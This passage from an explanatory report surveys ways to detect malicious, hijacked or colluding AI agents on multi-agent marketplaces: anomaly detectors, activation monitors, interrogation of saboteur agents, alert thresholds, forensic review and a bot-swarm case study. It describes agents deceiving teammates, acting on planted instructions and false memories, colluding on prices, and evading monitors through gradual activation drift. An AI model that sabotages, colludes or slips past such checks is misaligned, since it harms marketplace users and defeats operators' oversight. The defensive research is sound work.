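Pan and colleagues tested XG-Guard on six attack datasets, each with four arrangements of who could talk to whom. They measured how often a detector rates a malicious agent as more suspicious than a harmless one, where guessing would achieve 50%. XG-Guard scored between 87% and nearly 100%. It beat BlindGuard, an earlier detector that also trains without labelled attacks, in all 24 combinations. BlindGuard scored between 56% and 94%. G-Safeguard, which trains on labelled attacks, scored between 95% and 100%.

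In a test that attacked a chain of agents through their tools, 45.9% of the agents behaved maliciously or incorrectly after three rounds without any defence. When a defence cut suspected agents off from the others, this fell to 9.5% with XG-Guard and 16.8% with BlindGuard.

In these tests, XG-Guard always labelled the three agents with the highest scores as attackers. On a platform with no attackers, the same rule would cut off three innocent agents. An operator would need a score threshold instead, which is harder to set.

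XG-Guard's reliance on a shared theme is a bigger obstacle in a marketplace. Agents working on one question should all discuss roughly the same thing, but in a marketplace some agents sell shoes and others sell software, so an agent's distance from the average conversation is weak evidence that it is malicious. XG-Guard might work better among bids for a single job or replies in a single forum thread, provided most participants are honest. If attackers write most of the replies, they set the theme and the honest agents look abnormal.

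XG-Guard's scores for individual words would be useful to a human reviewer in any setting. In one example, it highlighted a phrase about finding personal details. It also sometimes highlights punctuation marks, so a reviewer can't treat the highlighting as a full explanation.

### System signals combined with meaning

Some attacks change how long an agent runs or how much it writes, while others change only what it writes. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence of both kinds of change. Its software records when each agent starts and finishes, and every call the agent makes to a model or tool. From this record it calculates features such as running time, token count and number of tool calls. It also converts each piece of text from the model into a vector.

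The baseline is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. When trained only on normal runs, it reconstructs them well but tends to make larger errors on anything else. The size of the error is the anomaly score. LumiMAS has one autoencoder for the system signals, one for the text, and a third that combines the compressed versions of both.

Solomon and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 harmless runs of each application and tested detectors on sets of 200 runs, half of which contained failures. The failures included attacks, but also hallucinations and biased answers, which can occur without an attacker. The combined detector averaged an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of 0.754. LogBERT, an existing detector that learns the usual order of log entries, averaged 63% and 0.668. The combined detector wrongly flagged an average of 26.7% of harmless runs (its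 false-positive rate). Other methods did worse on average, but a marketplace with 10,000 harmless runs a day would still get 2,670 false alarms a day at that rate.

Accuracy differed widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. In one attack, a web page lured the agent into repeatedly following deceptive links. This increased its activity, and the combined detector classified 94% of runs correctly. In another, false information in the agent's database changed its answers. The combined detector classified only 48% of those runs correctly, no better than chance, while the text-only autoencoder reached 72%. The system signals were almost useless against this attack, and adding them lowered accuracy. Operators should therefore check the separate scores as well as the combined one.

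The main advantage of LumiMAS is speed. The combined detector takes about 0.06 seconds per decision, compared with more than 8 seconds for the fastest method that uses a language model. An operator could use a fast detector on every run and send only the flagged runs to a slower model. Solomon and colleagues tried a second stage of this kind, which removed roughly 60% of the false positives but tended to label attacks as hallucinations. An operator that used those labels to separate malicious agents from faulty ones would fail to sanction some attackers.

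Baselines go out of date when agents change. Solomon and colleagues found that replacing an agent's tools made retraining necessary, but giving it a task with a similar meaning usually did not. Pan and colleagues warn that companies can update the models behind their services without notice, which may destabilise a detector. For example, an agent might start writing longer messages overnight because of an update its owner doesn't know about.

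An operator can check whether other agents from the same provider changed on the same day. If hundreds did, an update is the most likely cause, although a compromised extension they all use could produce the same pattern. The operator could then build a new baseline for those agents, but it should keep the old one until someone has ruled out an attack, because otherwise it might start treating malicious behaviour as normal.

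### Readings from inside the model

The text an agent writes may reveal almost nothing about an attack. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to answer whether hertz measure pitch. The attacker supplies fluent, mostly accurate passages about sound that nudge the agent towards answering "no". If the agent does so, the error looks like an ordinary mistake.

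Xu and colleagues look for signs of such attacks in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Their detector, AcMAS, takes the list of activations from the model's final layer at the end of each response. The baseline is the average of such lists from harmless runs, after scaling each to the same length. The score measures how far the new list points away from the baseline:

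δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

Here h is the new list of activations, μ is the baseline, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The score is 0 if they point in the same direction and rises as the angle between them grows. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.12, and a response that scores above it raises an alert.

In tests with planted instructions, manipulated tools and false memories, AcMAS had an F1 between 0.93 and 0.95 when the agents took turns in fixed rounds, and between 0.92 and 0.94 when each agent worked at its own pace. It wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of harmless cases. G-Safeguard, the strongest alternative in these tests, averaged an F1 of about 0.71 with fixed rounds and 0.43 without them. The results without fixed rounds are more relevant because agents on real platforms do not wait for each other.

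AcMAS needs little data to set up, as its performance levelled off with about 50 harmless runs in the baseline. Reading the activations adds about 2 milliseconds to a response. When AcMAS flags an agent, it can shift the activations back towards the baseline and have the model answer again, so the agent can continue its work.

Detection gets worse when agents move to a new subject area, until the operator adds harmless runs from that area to the baseline. Xu and colleagues leave open the problem of an attacker who shifts the activations gradually, but suggest updating the baseline only with behaviour the detector classified as harmless. This is unlikely to be enough, because a patient attacker would keep each step small enough to pass as harmless, as with the refund requests that rose by one every five days.

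AcMAS's results are among the strongest for any agent detector, but a marketplace can't use it on outside agents because it needs the model's activations. Companies that sell access to closed models generally do not release these. An owner who runs an open model could provide them, but the marketplace would have no simple way to verify that they came from the run in question. AcMAS is a better fit for a company that runs open models on its own machines and worries about outsiders hijacking them.

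### Questioning a suspect agent

*Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that operators who can't look inside agents question them to detect any that sabotage a team while appearing helpful. In the paper's experiments, a saboteur might argue for an inferior answer, steer the team towards a different question, present invented facts as common knowledge, or drag out the discussion. Dragging out the discussion barely affected the team's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but when all agents talked as equals it raised token use by 68%, which would have added to the bill of whoever paid for the agents.

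The detector, AgentXposed, starts with a personality profile. A language model reads an agent's role description and early messages and scores it from 1 to 10 on the six traits of HEXACO, a personality model from psychology whose traits include honesty-humility. The language model updates the scores as the conversation continues. If they move by more than one point on average, AgentXposed begins questioning the agent.

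Each question builds on the agent's previous answers. The approach borrows from the Reid technique, a police interrogation method that critics blame for false confessions. After every answer, the judging model scores the agent again, and AgentXposed identifies the saboteur by how much its profile has changed. The profile is only an impression drawn from text, so the method does not depend on whether a language model has a personality.

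Xie and colleagues tested AgentXposed on conversations in which agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answered multiple-choice questions. The F1 score ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the type of sabotage and how the team was organised. Agents that argued for inferior answers were the easiest to catch, but even in the best case about one in six of the agents it flagged was harmless. Agents that dragged out the discussion were the hardest to catch, and AgentXposed missed 44% of them in teams of equals. It did better against attackers that did not try to hide, with F1 scores above 0.89 in teams with a coordinator.

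In these tests, Xie and colleagues compared HEXACO only with two other personality models, Myers-Briggs and the Big Five, and both did worse. This supports HEXACO as the choice of profile, but it doesn't show that profiling and questioning work better than simply asking a language model to read the conversation and name the saboteur.

AgentXposed needs only what a marketplace already has, plus the agent's replies, but it may not work there. Sudden stubbornness may well be a sign of sabotage in a team with a common goal, but in a price negotiation it may be part of the agent's job. A malicious owner can also prepare an agent for questioning, and newer models may be better at keeping up a pretence than the one tested.

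A marketplace could learn more by asking an agent questions whose answers it can check. When the reseller's agent requests 14 refunds, the operator can ask which order each request concerns and what was wrong with the goods, then compare the answers with delivery records and other buyers' complaints. If 12 of the requests concern one faulty batch, the alert has an innocent explanation. If the agent reports damage to goods that have not arrived, the operator has evidence that does not depend on interpreting the agent's personality. A hijacked agent might repeat the attacker's story, so the operator should also ask the owner the same questions through a channel the agent does not control.

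## Setting the alert threshold and confirming a case

An alert like the one about the reseller's 14 refund requests may lead to a warning, a suspension or no action. Before choosing, the operator needs to know how likely the alert is to be right, which depends on both how accurate the detector is and how rare misconduct is.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a platform checks 100,000 posts, and 1.48% of them are malicious, the rate 10a Labs found on Moltbook. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious posts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

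| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,332 | 4,926 | 6,258 |
| Not flagged | 148 | 93,594 | 93,742 |
| Total | 1,480 | 98,520 | 100,000 |

Only 1,332 of the 6,258 flagged posts are malicious, a precision of about 21%. In general,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of posts that are malicious, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-positive rate. Catching every malicious post would raise precision only to 23%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would leave 493 false alerts and raise it to about 73%.

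People who look only at a detector's error rates tend to overlook how common malicious agents are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned of it in 2000 in network intrusion detection. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that it is still unclear how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

Solomon and colleagues' combined detector had an average precision of 75% in tests where half the runs were abnormal. If only 1.48% of runs were abnormal, the same error rates would give a precision of about 4%. They also chose the alert threshold on sets that were half abnormal, so a platform with a smaller share of abnormal runs would need a stricter one.

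A detector that catches fewer unsafe runs can still be a better basis for accusing an agent if more of the runs it flags are actually unsafe. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a detector that uses a language model to label an agent's actions as benign, suspicious or malicious. It flags a run after one malicious label or three suspicious ones. This caught 81.5% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. A second version, which called the model only when certain rules were triggered, caught 72.8% and wrongly flagged 5.9%. At the Moltbook rate, about 9% of the runs flagged by the first version would be unsafe, compared with 16% for the second.

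### Deriving the threshold from costs

A precision of 21% may be enough for some responses. Let p be the probability that the agent is malicious, B the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and C the harm that acting would do to an innocent owner. The operator should act when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

The table applies this to the reseller's agent, using invented amounts. Each row shows only the additional harm done and prevented compared with the row above, because losses that a hold would already have prevented should not be counted as a benefit of a ban.

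| Response | Extra harm to an innocent owner | Extra harm prevented if malicious | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold refunds for a day | $10 | $190 | 5% |
| Suspend for a week | $300 | $300 | 50% |
| Ban permanently | $4,500 | $500 | 90% |

An alert with a 21% chance of being right justifies the hold but not the suspension. At 73%, the operator could suspend the agent but still not ban it. A brief hold needs less evidence because it does little harm to an innocent owner and the operator can reverse it.

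In many countries, a civil claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not, which makes sense if wrongly accepting a claim is as harmful as wrongly rejecting it. Criminal courts require much stronger proof because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. A platform could use the civil standard for suspensions and something closer to the criminal standard for bans.

The formula requires a probability for the individual case, and a detector's score usually isn't a probability. Precision doesn't provide it either, because it is an average over all alerts, and a case far above the alert threshold is more likely to be malicious than one just over it. To estimate the probability, the operator can group past alerts by score and calculate what share of each group reviewers confirmed. The operator also has to include the owner's losses in C, not just its own lost fees, or it will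 ban too readily.

An alert that only sends a case to a reviewer can have a lower threshold. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious computer commands, recommends accepting more false alerts when analysts are available to review them, because a stricter detector might miss real attacks. But analysts have limited time, and reviewing the 6,258 alerts above at five minutes each would take more than 520 hours.

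### Waiting for more evidence

When one alert is too weak, the operator can wait for more observations. A sequential test updates a running score after each one and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. The score is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observations would be from a malicious agent than from an honest one:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × P(xₜ | malicious) / P(xₜ | honest), with M₀ = 1

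Suppose the marketplace compares every refund claim with the delivery record. The record contradicts 60% of claims from malicious agents and 10% of claims from honest ones, whose owners sometimes make mistakes. A contradicted claim therefore multiplies the score by 6, and a claim that matches the record multiplies it by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

| Claim | Delivery record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contradicts | 6 |
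| 2 | Contradicts | 36 |
| 3 | Agrees | 16 |
| 4 | Contradicts | 96 |
| 5 | Agrees | 43 |
| 6 | Contradicts | 256 |

With a limit of 100, the test raises the alarm at the sixth claim. If the probabilities are right, an honest agent has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the test runs. In general, a limit of 1/α keeps this chance at or below α.

The probability that an agent is malicious depends on how common malicious agents are as well as on its score, so a score above 100 does not mean the agent is 99% likely to be malicious. If 1.48% of agents are malicious, a score of 256 implies a probability of about 79%, which is enough for the week's suspension in the earlier table but not for the ban. One more contradicted claim would raise the probability to about 96%.

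In this example, a malicious agent reaches the limit after six or seven claims on average, which takes more than three days at two claims a day. Reducing the risk of a false alarm from 1% to 0.1% takes about three more claims. The operator can hold the refunds while it collects the evidence. It also has to check that the observations are independent, because one courier's faulty scanner could contradict all the claims.

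An ordinary statistical test does not account for repeated checking. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 streams of results and calculated a 95% confidence interval after every result, up to 3,000 per stream. The ordinary interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the streams. Intervals designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider on average at the end, so reaching a conclusion with them takes longer.

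In practice, an operator has to estimate the likelihood ratio from past cases. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that may be failing at a task. Another model scores each step, and a simple classifier trained on finished runs turns the scores so far into a likelihood ratio. A separate set of successful runs then determines the limit. In experiments on six datasets and three agents, a few hundred labelled runs were enough.

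To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, their method needs at least 299 successful runs to set the limit. A marketplace would need at least 299 runs that reviewers had confirmed as honest. The guarantee applies only while honest agents keep behaving as they did in those runs. Even then, a 1% rate among 10,000 honest agents could mean 100 false accusations.

The running score reacts slowly when an outsider hijacks an agent with a long honest history. After 20 claims that agree with the record, the score is so low that it would take 12 contradicted claims in a row to reach 100. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) avoids this by never letting the score fall below its starting value, so three contradicted claims are enough. But if the operator keeps monitoring, even an honest agent will eventually trigger a false alarm. With a limit of 100, the average wait for a false alarm is at least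 100 claims, which could be as little as 50 days for the reseller. An operator that uses CUSUM continuously should set a much higher limit.

### Confirming what happened

Before a serious sanction, someone has to investigate, starting with the evidence that will disappear first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence by how soon it disappears. The text in the model's context when it acted usually vanishes unless somebody recorded it. Logs last longer if they exist, while an agent's memory and the documents it consults can change. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend that period when an investigation requires it. The marketplace should therefore ask the reseller to preserve the agent's files as soon as it opens a case.

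The investigator then reconstructs the event. For the 14 refunds, this means matching each request in the marketplace's log with an order, a delivery record and, if the owner cooperates, whatever the agent read beforehand. Running the agent again with the same inputs can help, but the result may differ because the model's output is partly random or because the provider has updated the model. A failed replay therefore doesn't establish whether the agent was at fault.

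The next step is to check for innocent explanations, such as the faulty batch or a recent change to the agent. When Solomon and colleagues gave a travel-planning agent a tool for checking the weather, their detector's false-positive rate rose from 25% to 89%. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also advise investigators to consider whether the system caused harm while working as intended, without any attack.

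If the misconduct was real, the investigator tries to find its cause.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The owner built the agent to cheat | Instructions to invent damage; the same scheme in the owner's other agents | Someone else may have changed the instructions |
| An outsider hijacked it | Planted text that the agent read before its first false claim | The owner may have planted the text |
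| The agent chose to cheat | An ordinary goal, no planted text, and false claims that recur in replays | The owner may have withheld instructions |
| The agent is faulty | Errors that benefit nobody, such as refund requests for the wrong orders | A cheat may add harmless errors as cover |

To test the hijacking explanation, the investigator can run the agent 20 times with the suspicious text and 20 times without it. If the agent makes false claims in 18 of the runs with the text and in none of the runs without it, the text probably caused them. The investigator must also confirm from the log that the agent had read the text before it acted. This can be hard to determine. In *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a human expert and a language model agreed on 70 of 76 ambiguous runs, and most of their disagreements were about whether the agent had taken in the planted content.

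Reasoning traces, the notes a model writes while working, may help an investigator judge an agent's motive. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls them the closest approximation to an agent's intent. Since they are also model output, the investigator should check them against the agent's recorded actions.

How confidently an investigator can identify the cause depends on what they can inspect. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can trace the behaviour to tampered training examples with high confidence. The firm using the assistant has the logs but not the model, so it reaches its finding with medium confidence. A regulator who sees only outputs can show that the harm was systematic but not what caused it. A marketplace investigating an outside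 agent is often close to the regulator's position. It may be able to prove that the refund claims were false without knowing why the agent made them, which justifies stopping the refunds but not necessarily punishing the owner. Nobody has yet tested Dehghantanha and Homayoun's proposed procedure on a body of real investigations.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that missing inputs made it harder to assign responsibility. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts identify the component responsible and the decisive step. With complete records, a language model identified the right component in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Re-running the system from the suspected step raised step accuracy only to 33.3%.

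Chen and colleagues' definition of responsibility is also better suited to deciding what to repair than whom to penalize. If one agent invents a fact and another agent, whose job is to check it, fails to catch it, they assign the failure to the checker. A marketplace that copied this rule could punish the checker instead of the agent that lied.

### Who should review the case

A fraud or security specialist who did not build the detector should decide whether the misconduct happened. For a ban, a second person should try to disprove the finding. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used a similar procedure in *Catching One in Five* to look for defects in a food-ordering agent. Initial reviews raised 147 suspected problems, but only 85 remained after a second reviewer tried to refute them.

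People also disagree about what counts as a violation. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether agents had respected the safety limits of their tasks, and agreed on 80% of 160 runs. Verdicts from the language model GPT-5.4 matched those of individual annotators 78.1% of the time, and 85.2% of the time when both annotators agreed. In *DailySafe* (2026), verdicts from a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched manually checked safety judgements on 269 of 300 interactions.

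When violations are rare, a judge model can agree with a human on nearly every case even if many of its accusations are false. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge built on the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with a human on 95.5% of 855 responses, but a judge that called every response safe would have agreed on 90%. Of the 114 responses the Claude judge called unsafe, the human considered 35 safe, so its precision was 69%.

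*PROBE* (2026) reports a much worse result. A language model checking whether agents had broken company policies flagged 159 of 207 cases, while human reviewers found violations in only 42. The model caught 38 of those 42, but 76% of its flags were false, including all of its flags for one critical policy. A marketplace that used this model to check alerts would confirm most of the false ones.

Long records can also be harder to judge. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three language-model judges that assessed whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, since long runs can differ in other ways. An operator should still measure a reviewer's accuracy separately for long cases, because one overall figure could hide many false accusations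 against agents that do complicated work.

Models do better with narrow questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that models agreed strongly with humans on whether a coding agent had read forbidden files or damaged its environment. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions overall, which required combining evidence from a whole log. In *SecRespond* (2026), models graded agents' responses to security breaches against a detailed checklist, and their scores correlated at 0.96 with a human expert's. It would therefore be better to ask a model whether the delivery record for a particular order contradicts the refund claim than to ask whether the agent is malicious.

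The reviewer's findings also have to reach whoever can act on them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, an automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model noted possible bugs in 125. But the model's scoring form had no category for errors in confirming orders or tracking the basket, and the automatic check did not use the model's scores. A marketplace needs a category for each offence in its rules and a defined next step for each finding.

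The closest evidence from a live platform concerns custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure for particular purposes. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Shen and colleagues collected more than 750,000 of them and used a language model's scores and human review to identify 2,051 that broke OpenAI's terms. The reported precision was about 73%, which is high enough to choose cases for investigation but too low for bans under the thresholds above.

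For now, it seems reasonable to let a model gather the evidence and answer narrow questions while a person decides on bans. A serious case also shouldn't close automatically when the model clears the suspect, because the model reads text that the suspect wrote, which could include instructions aimed at the model.

### Estimating what the detector missed

Neither reviews of alerts nor successful appeals reveal malicious agents that never triggered an alert. An operator might try to work out the total from the share of posts that the detector flags:

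π = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

In the opening example, this formula gives (0.06258 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1.48%, which is correct. But if the false-positive rate were actually 6%, the same flagged share would imply that only 0.3% of posts were malicious. The formula fails completely if the detector never flags anything, as with the check on the food-ordering agent.

The operator can estimate the share of attacks the detector catches by planting test agents. Without telling the reviewers, it creates accounts that commit known misconduct against other test accounts, so that no customer loses money. If the detector catches 40 of 50, its estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. This estimate covers only the kinds of misconduct the operator thought to imitate.

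Random audits can uncover kinds it did not think of. The operator draws unflagged accounts by lot and has people investigate them as thoroughly as flagged ones. If they find no malicious agent among n accounts, the 95% upper bound on the malicious share is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately p = 3/n

If an audit of 600 unflagged accounts finds no malicious ones, the upper bound on the malicious share is about 0.5%, so up to about 50 of every 10,000 unflagged accounts could still be malicious. This bound assumes that the auditors would have recognised any malicious agent they examined.

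An audit can find nothing even when the detector has missed many malicious posts. In the opening example, the detector missed 148 malicious posts among 93,742 unflagged ones. An audit of 600 unflagged posts would find none of the 148 about 39% of the time. Small audits can still expose a serious problem. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), an author checked 29 messages that automatic detectors had passed and found mistreatment in four, an estimated share of 13.8% with an interval from 5.5% to 30.6%. The 29 messages were not a simple random sample.

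An operator can get more from the same number of audits by concentrating on doubtful accounts. If it has 10,000 unflagged accounts, it might audit 300 of the 1,000 with the highest scores and 300 of the other 9,000. Each malicious agent found in the first group stands for about 3.3 accounts, and each one found in the second stands for 30. If auditors find three in the first group and one in the second, the estimated total is 40 malicious agents. The second group still needs some audits, because otherwise the estimate would miss any attacker who kept a low score.

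Ameur and colleagues combine this weighting with a model's prediction for every case. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as the operator selects cases at random with known probabilities. In their partly simulated test of four agents, correcting a judge's results with fixed error rates gave estimated success rates that were off by up to 24.5 percentage points. With random human audits, the average error stayed below 0.3 points for every agent.

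## Finding agents that act together

An owner who wants 14 fraudulent refunds a day could have seven agents request two each, which is the normal rate for the reseller's agent. A detector that scores each agent against its own history would not flag any of them, so the operator has to compare agents with one another to see the fraud. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes such comparisons as assuming that genuine users differ in what they do and when, so accounts that behave alike may be working together. The assumption is weaker for AI agents, since thousands of them may run on the same model and wake at the same intervals.

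A group of agents that act together may belong to one owner, as in a Sybil attack, or to separate owners who have agreed to collude. Agents may also coordinate without any owner asking them to, as when pricing agents learn to keep prices high.

These cases call for different evidence and different penalties. Accounts with one owner often share a wallet or a device, and the operator can add up their refunds as if one agent had requested them all. Colluding owners usually share neither, so the operator has to look for evidence in how their agents interact. If no owner asked for the coordination, it is unclear who should be penalised. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) warns that organisations could then be sanctioned for behaviour they never programmed.

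### Links through money, devices and dealings

The most direct evidence of a common owner is a shared resource, such as the wallet that funded several accounts, the device that registered them, or a login credential. Some resources are so common that sharing them means little. A standard formula from text search gives rare ones more weight:

w = ln(1 + N / n)

Here N is the number of agents on the platform and n is the number that use the resource. Among 10,000 agents, a wallet that funded five of them has a weight of 7.6, while a hosting service that runs 4,000 of them has a weight of about 1.3. A careful owner can avoid these links by paying for separate wallets and connections, but this makes each extra account more expensive.

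Payments and reviews can also reveal a group. In a closed loop, money or praise circulates among the same few accounts, as when A pays B, B pays C and C pays A, or when Sybil reviewers on a registry such as ERC-8004 praise one another. A simpler pattern is a set of buyers who all deal with the same seller and nobody else. Suppose 60% of honest new buyers use only one seller in their first week. One such buyer is then no sign of collusion, but if a seller has 30 new buyers who are honest and choose independently, the chance that none of them buys from anyone else that week is 0.6³⁰, or about 1 in 4.5 million. A company whose 30 agents all need the same translation service would produce the same pattern, so the operator should check whether the buyers had any use for what they bought.

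When agents have separate owners, a marketplace can use the methods of competition authorities. According to Idowu and colleagues, these authorities screen bids and prices for signs such as unusually similar prices or bidders who take turns winning, and then audit the cases that stand out. Some screens still work when only part of the group colludes. The audit is necessary because no screen can distinguish collusion from independent responses to the same rise in costs.

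### Shared timing

Suppose two agents are each active in 5% of the minutes in a day. If they act independently, the expected number of minutes in which both are active is

1,440 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 3.6

Two agents that share 40 minutes therefore look suspicious. But an operator with 10,000 agents has to compare about 50 million pairs, and some will overlap heavily by luck. An independent pair has only about a 0.4% chance of sharing 10 or more minutes, yet a threshold of 10 minutes would flag about 200,000 innocent pairs.

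The usual remedy is to divide the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction). To keep the risk of flagging even one independent pair below 5%, the operator can allow each pair a chance of 0.05 / 50,000,000, or one in a billion. This raises the limit to 21 shared minutes. The pair with 40 shared minutes is still far above it, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

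A shared schedule can make unrelated agents look coordinated. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour in some setups. If two agents on the default setting wake in the same minute and contact the platform each time, their activity coincides 48 times a day without any coordination. Even if 10,000 owners started their agents at random moments, one pair in 30 would wake in the same minute, which makes about 1.7 million pairs. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons doesn't solve this problem, because these agents really do act at the same time.

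The operator can correct for schedules by comparing mismatched days, such as one agent's Monday with the other's Tuesday. If the two agents still share 38 minutes on average, their daily routines explain nearly all of the 40. If they share only four, something made them act together on that day. It may have been a popular thread. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that trends and memes align people's behaviour without any manipulation, so the operator should also check how many unrelated agents responded to the same thread at the same time.

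Comparing mismatched days will miss a campaign that posts at the same time every day. Attackers can also spread out their activity, and *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites research in which coordinated accounts adjusted their posting intervals.

### Similar content and shared models

Very active accounts tend to resemble each other simply because they share so much. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, correct for this on social media. They look at which posts, hashtags and links each account shares, give rare items more weight with the formula above, and calculate a similarity score for each pair of accounts. They then estimate how similar two equally active accounts would be if they picked items at random in proportion to each item's popularity. After B = 100,000 random draws, the pair's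 p-value is

p = (1 + β) / (1 + B)

where β is the number of draws at least as similar as the real pair. A low value means that activity and popularity do not explain the resemblance.

In data on an influence operation from Cuba, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Random choices would have made the less active pair at least this similar less than 1% of the time, but the more active pair over 90% of the time. A platform using a fixed similarity threshold would have flagged both pairs or neither.

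Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine sets of accounts that a platform had linked to influence operations, together with ordinary accounts that posted about related topics. The best version multiplied the p-values across all types of content and all partners. On average, it had about a 75% chance of ranking an account from an operation as more suspicious than an ordinary one. This chance was close to 100% for an operation from Venezuela but only 34%, worse than guessing, for one from Iran. The method also needs a fair amount of activity per account, and about half of the operations' accounts had too little to be scored. It would not have scored the 112 Moltbook accounts that posted cryptocurrency scam links about once each.

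The scores can only rank accounts for review, partly because Silva and colleagues did not correct for the number of pairs tested. With 100,000 draws, the lowest possible p-value is about 1 in 100,000, so up to 500 of 50 million innocent pairs would reach it by chance.

Near-identical text used to be one of the easiest signs of a campaign to spot, but a language model can reword every message. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested detectors by planting campaigns written by a language model in data from 195 public Telegram channels, so the campaign messages were known in advance. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting failed once the campaigns reworded their messages, dropped the links or staggered their posts. A detector that compared meanings across languages still found loud campaigns, even translated ones, but missed quiet ones. Its false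 alarms also affected some political perspectives more than others.

They then repeated the test in a simulation of Telegram in which a language model wrote all the messages. Every detector failed, because the ordinary messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones. This result is probably more relevant to a forum full of agents. Owners who give their agents different instructions may produce more variety than the simulation did, but two agents may still phrase a warning the same way only because they run on the same model.

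An operator can estimate how similar two agents' posts would be just because they use the same model. To do this, it has the model write a few hundred posts on the same topic, each in a separate session, and measures how similar they are. If the two agents' posts are no more similar than these, the resemblance is no reason for suspicion. The operator first has to know which model each agent uses, and outside owners may lie about it.

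### From pairs to groups

After correcting the links for chance and schedules, the operator can draw a graph with agents as points and connect the pairs that still look suspicious. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes two ways to use several kinds of evidence. The operator can merge all the evidence into one graph or keep each kind on its own layer. Separate layers let a reviewer see whether two agents share a wallet or only a posting time.

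The simplest rule puts agents in the same group if any chain of links connects them, but even a low rate of false links can merge unrelated agents. Among 10,000 agents, falsely linking one pair in 10,000 creates about 5,000 false links, an average of one per agent because each link involves two agents. Above that average, randomly placed links start to join a large share of the platform's agents into a single group.

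Clustering methods avoid this by looking for sets of agents with many more links among themselves than chance would produce. If 25 of the 28 pairs in a group of eight agents are linked, the group does not depend on any single link, and one false link to an outsider would not pull the outsider in. The evidence is stronger when the links are of different kinds. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, a fake-review detector that combines a graph of reviews with the meaning of their text, so it can pick out accounts that both post at similar times and write alike.

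### A bot swarm on a new marketplace

Agoragentic, a marketplace where agents buy services from each other, published an account of an attack in March 2026, days after its launch. A seller called Revenue Cell 27b3 registered on 2 March and offered 15 services at $0.01 per call, the minimum price. Thirty buyer accounts then called only those services. They made 6,039 of the 6,281 calls on the marketplace, or 96%, in under four hours.

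The money moved between wallets that the company said one operator controlled. The marketplace kept 5% of each payment, so the whole campaign would have cost the operator only about $3 in fees. The fake sales took the seller past the 100 successful calls it needed for an "Audited" rating and inflated the totals on the marketplace's homepage. An AI review had approved all 15 services, which did work as described, but the buyers were fraudulent.

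Agoragentic had already built five fraud detectors but had not connected them to the scheduler that was supposed to run them, so they caught nothing. Staff found the swarm in a manual audit of the database. The company claims that each detector would have caught it, but its own figures support that claim better for some detectors than for others.

| Detector | Evidence the company cites | How convincing it is |
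|---|---|---|
| Sybil cluster | Five accounts created in 17 seconds | Strong for that batch, but the nine accounts behind about 83% of the calls registered over 106 minutes |
| Velocity spike | 1,150 calls from one buyer in a session | Plausible |
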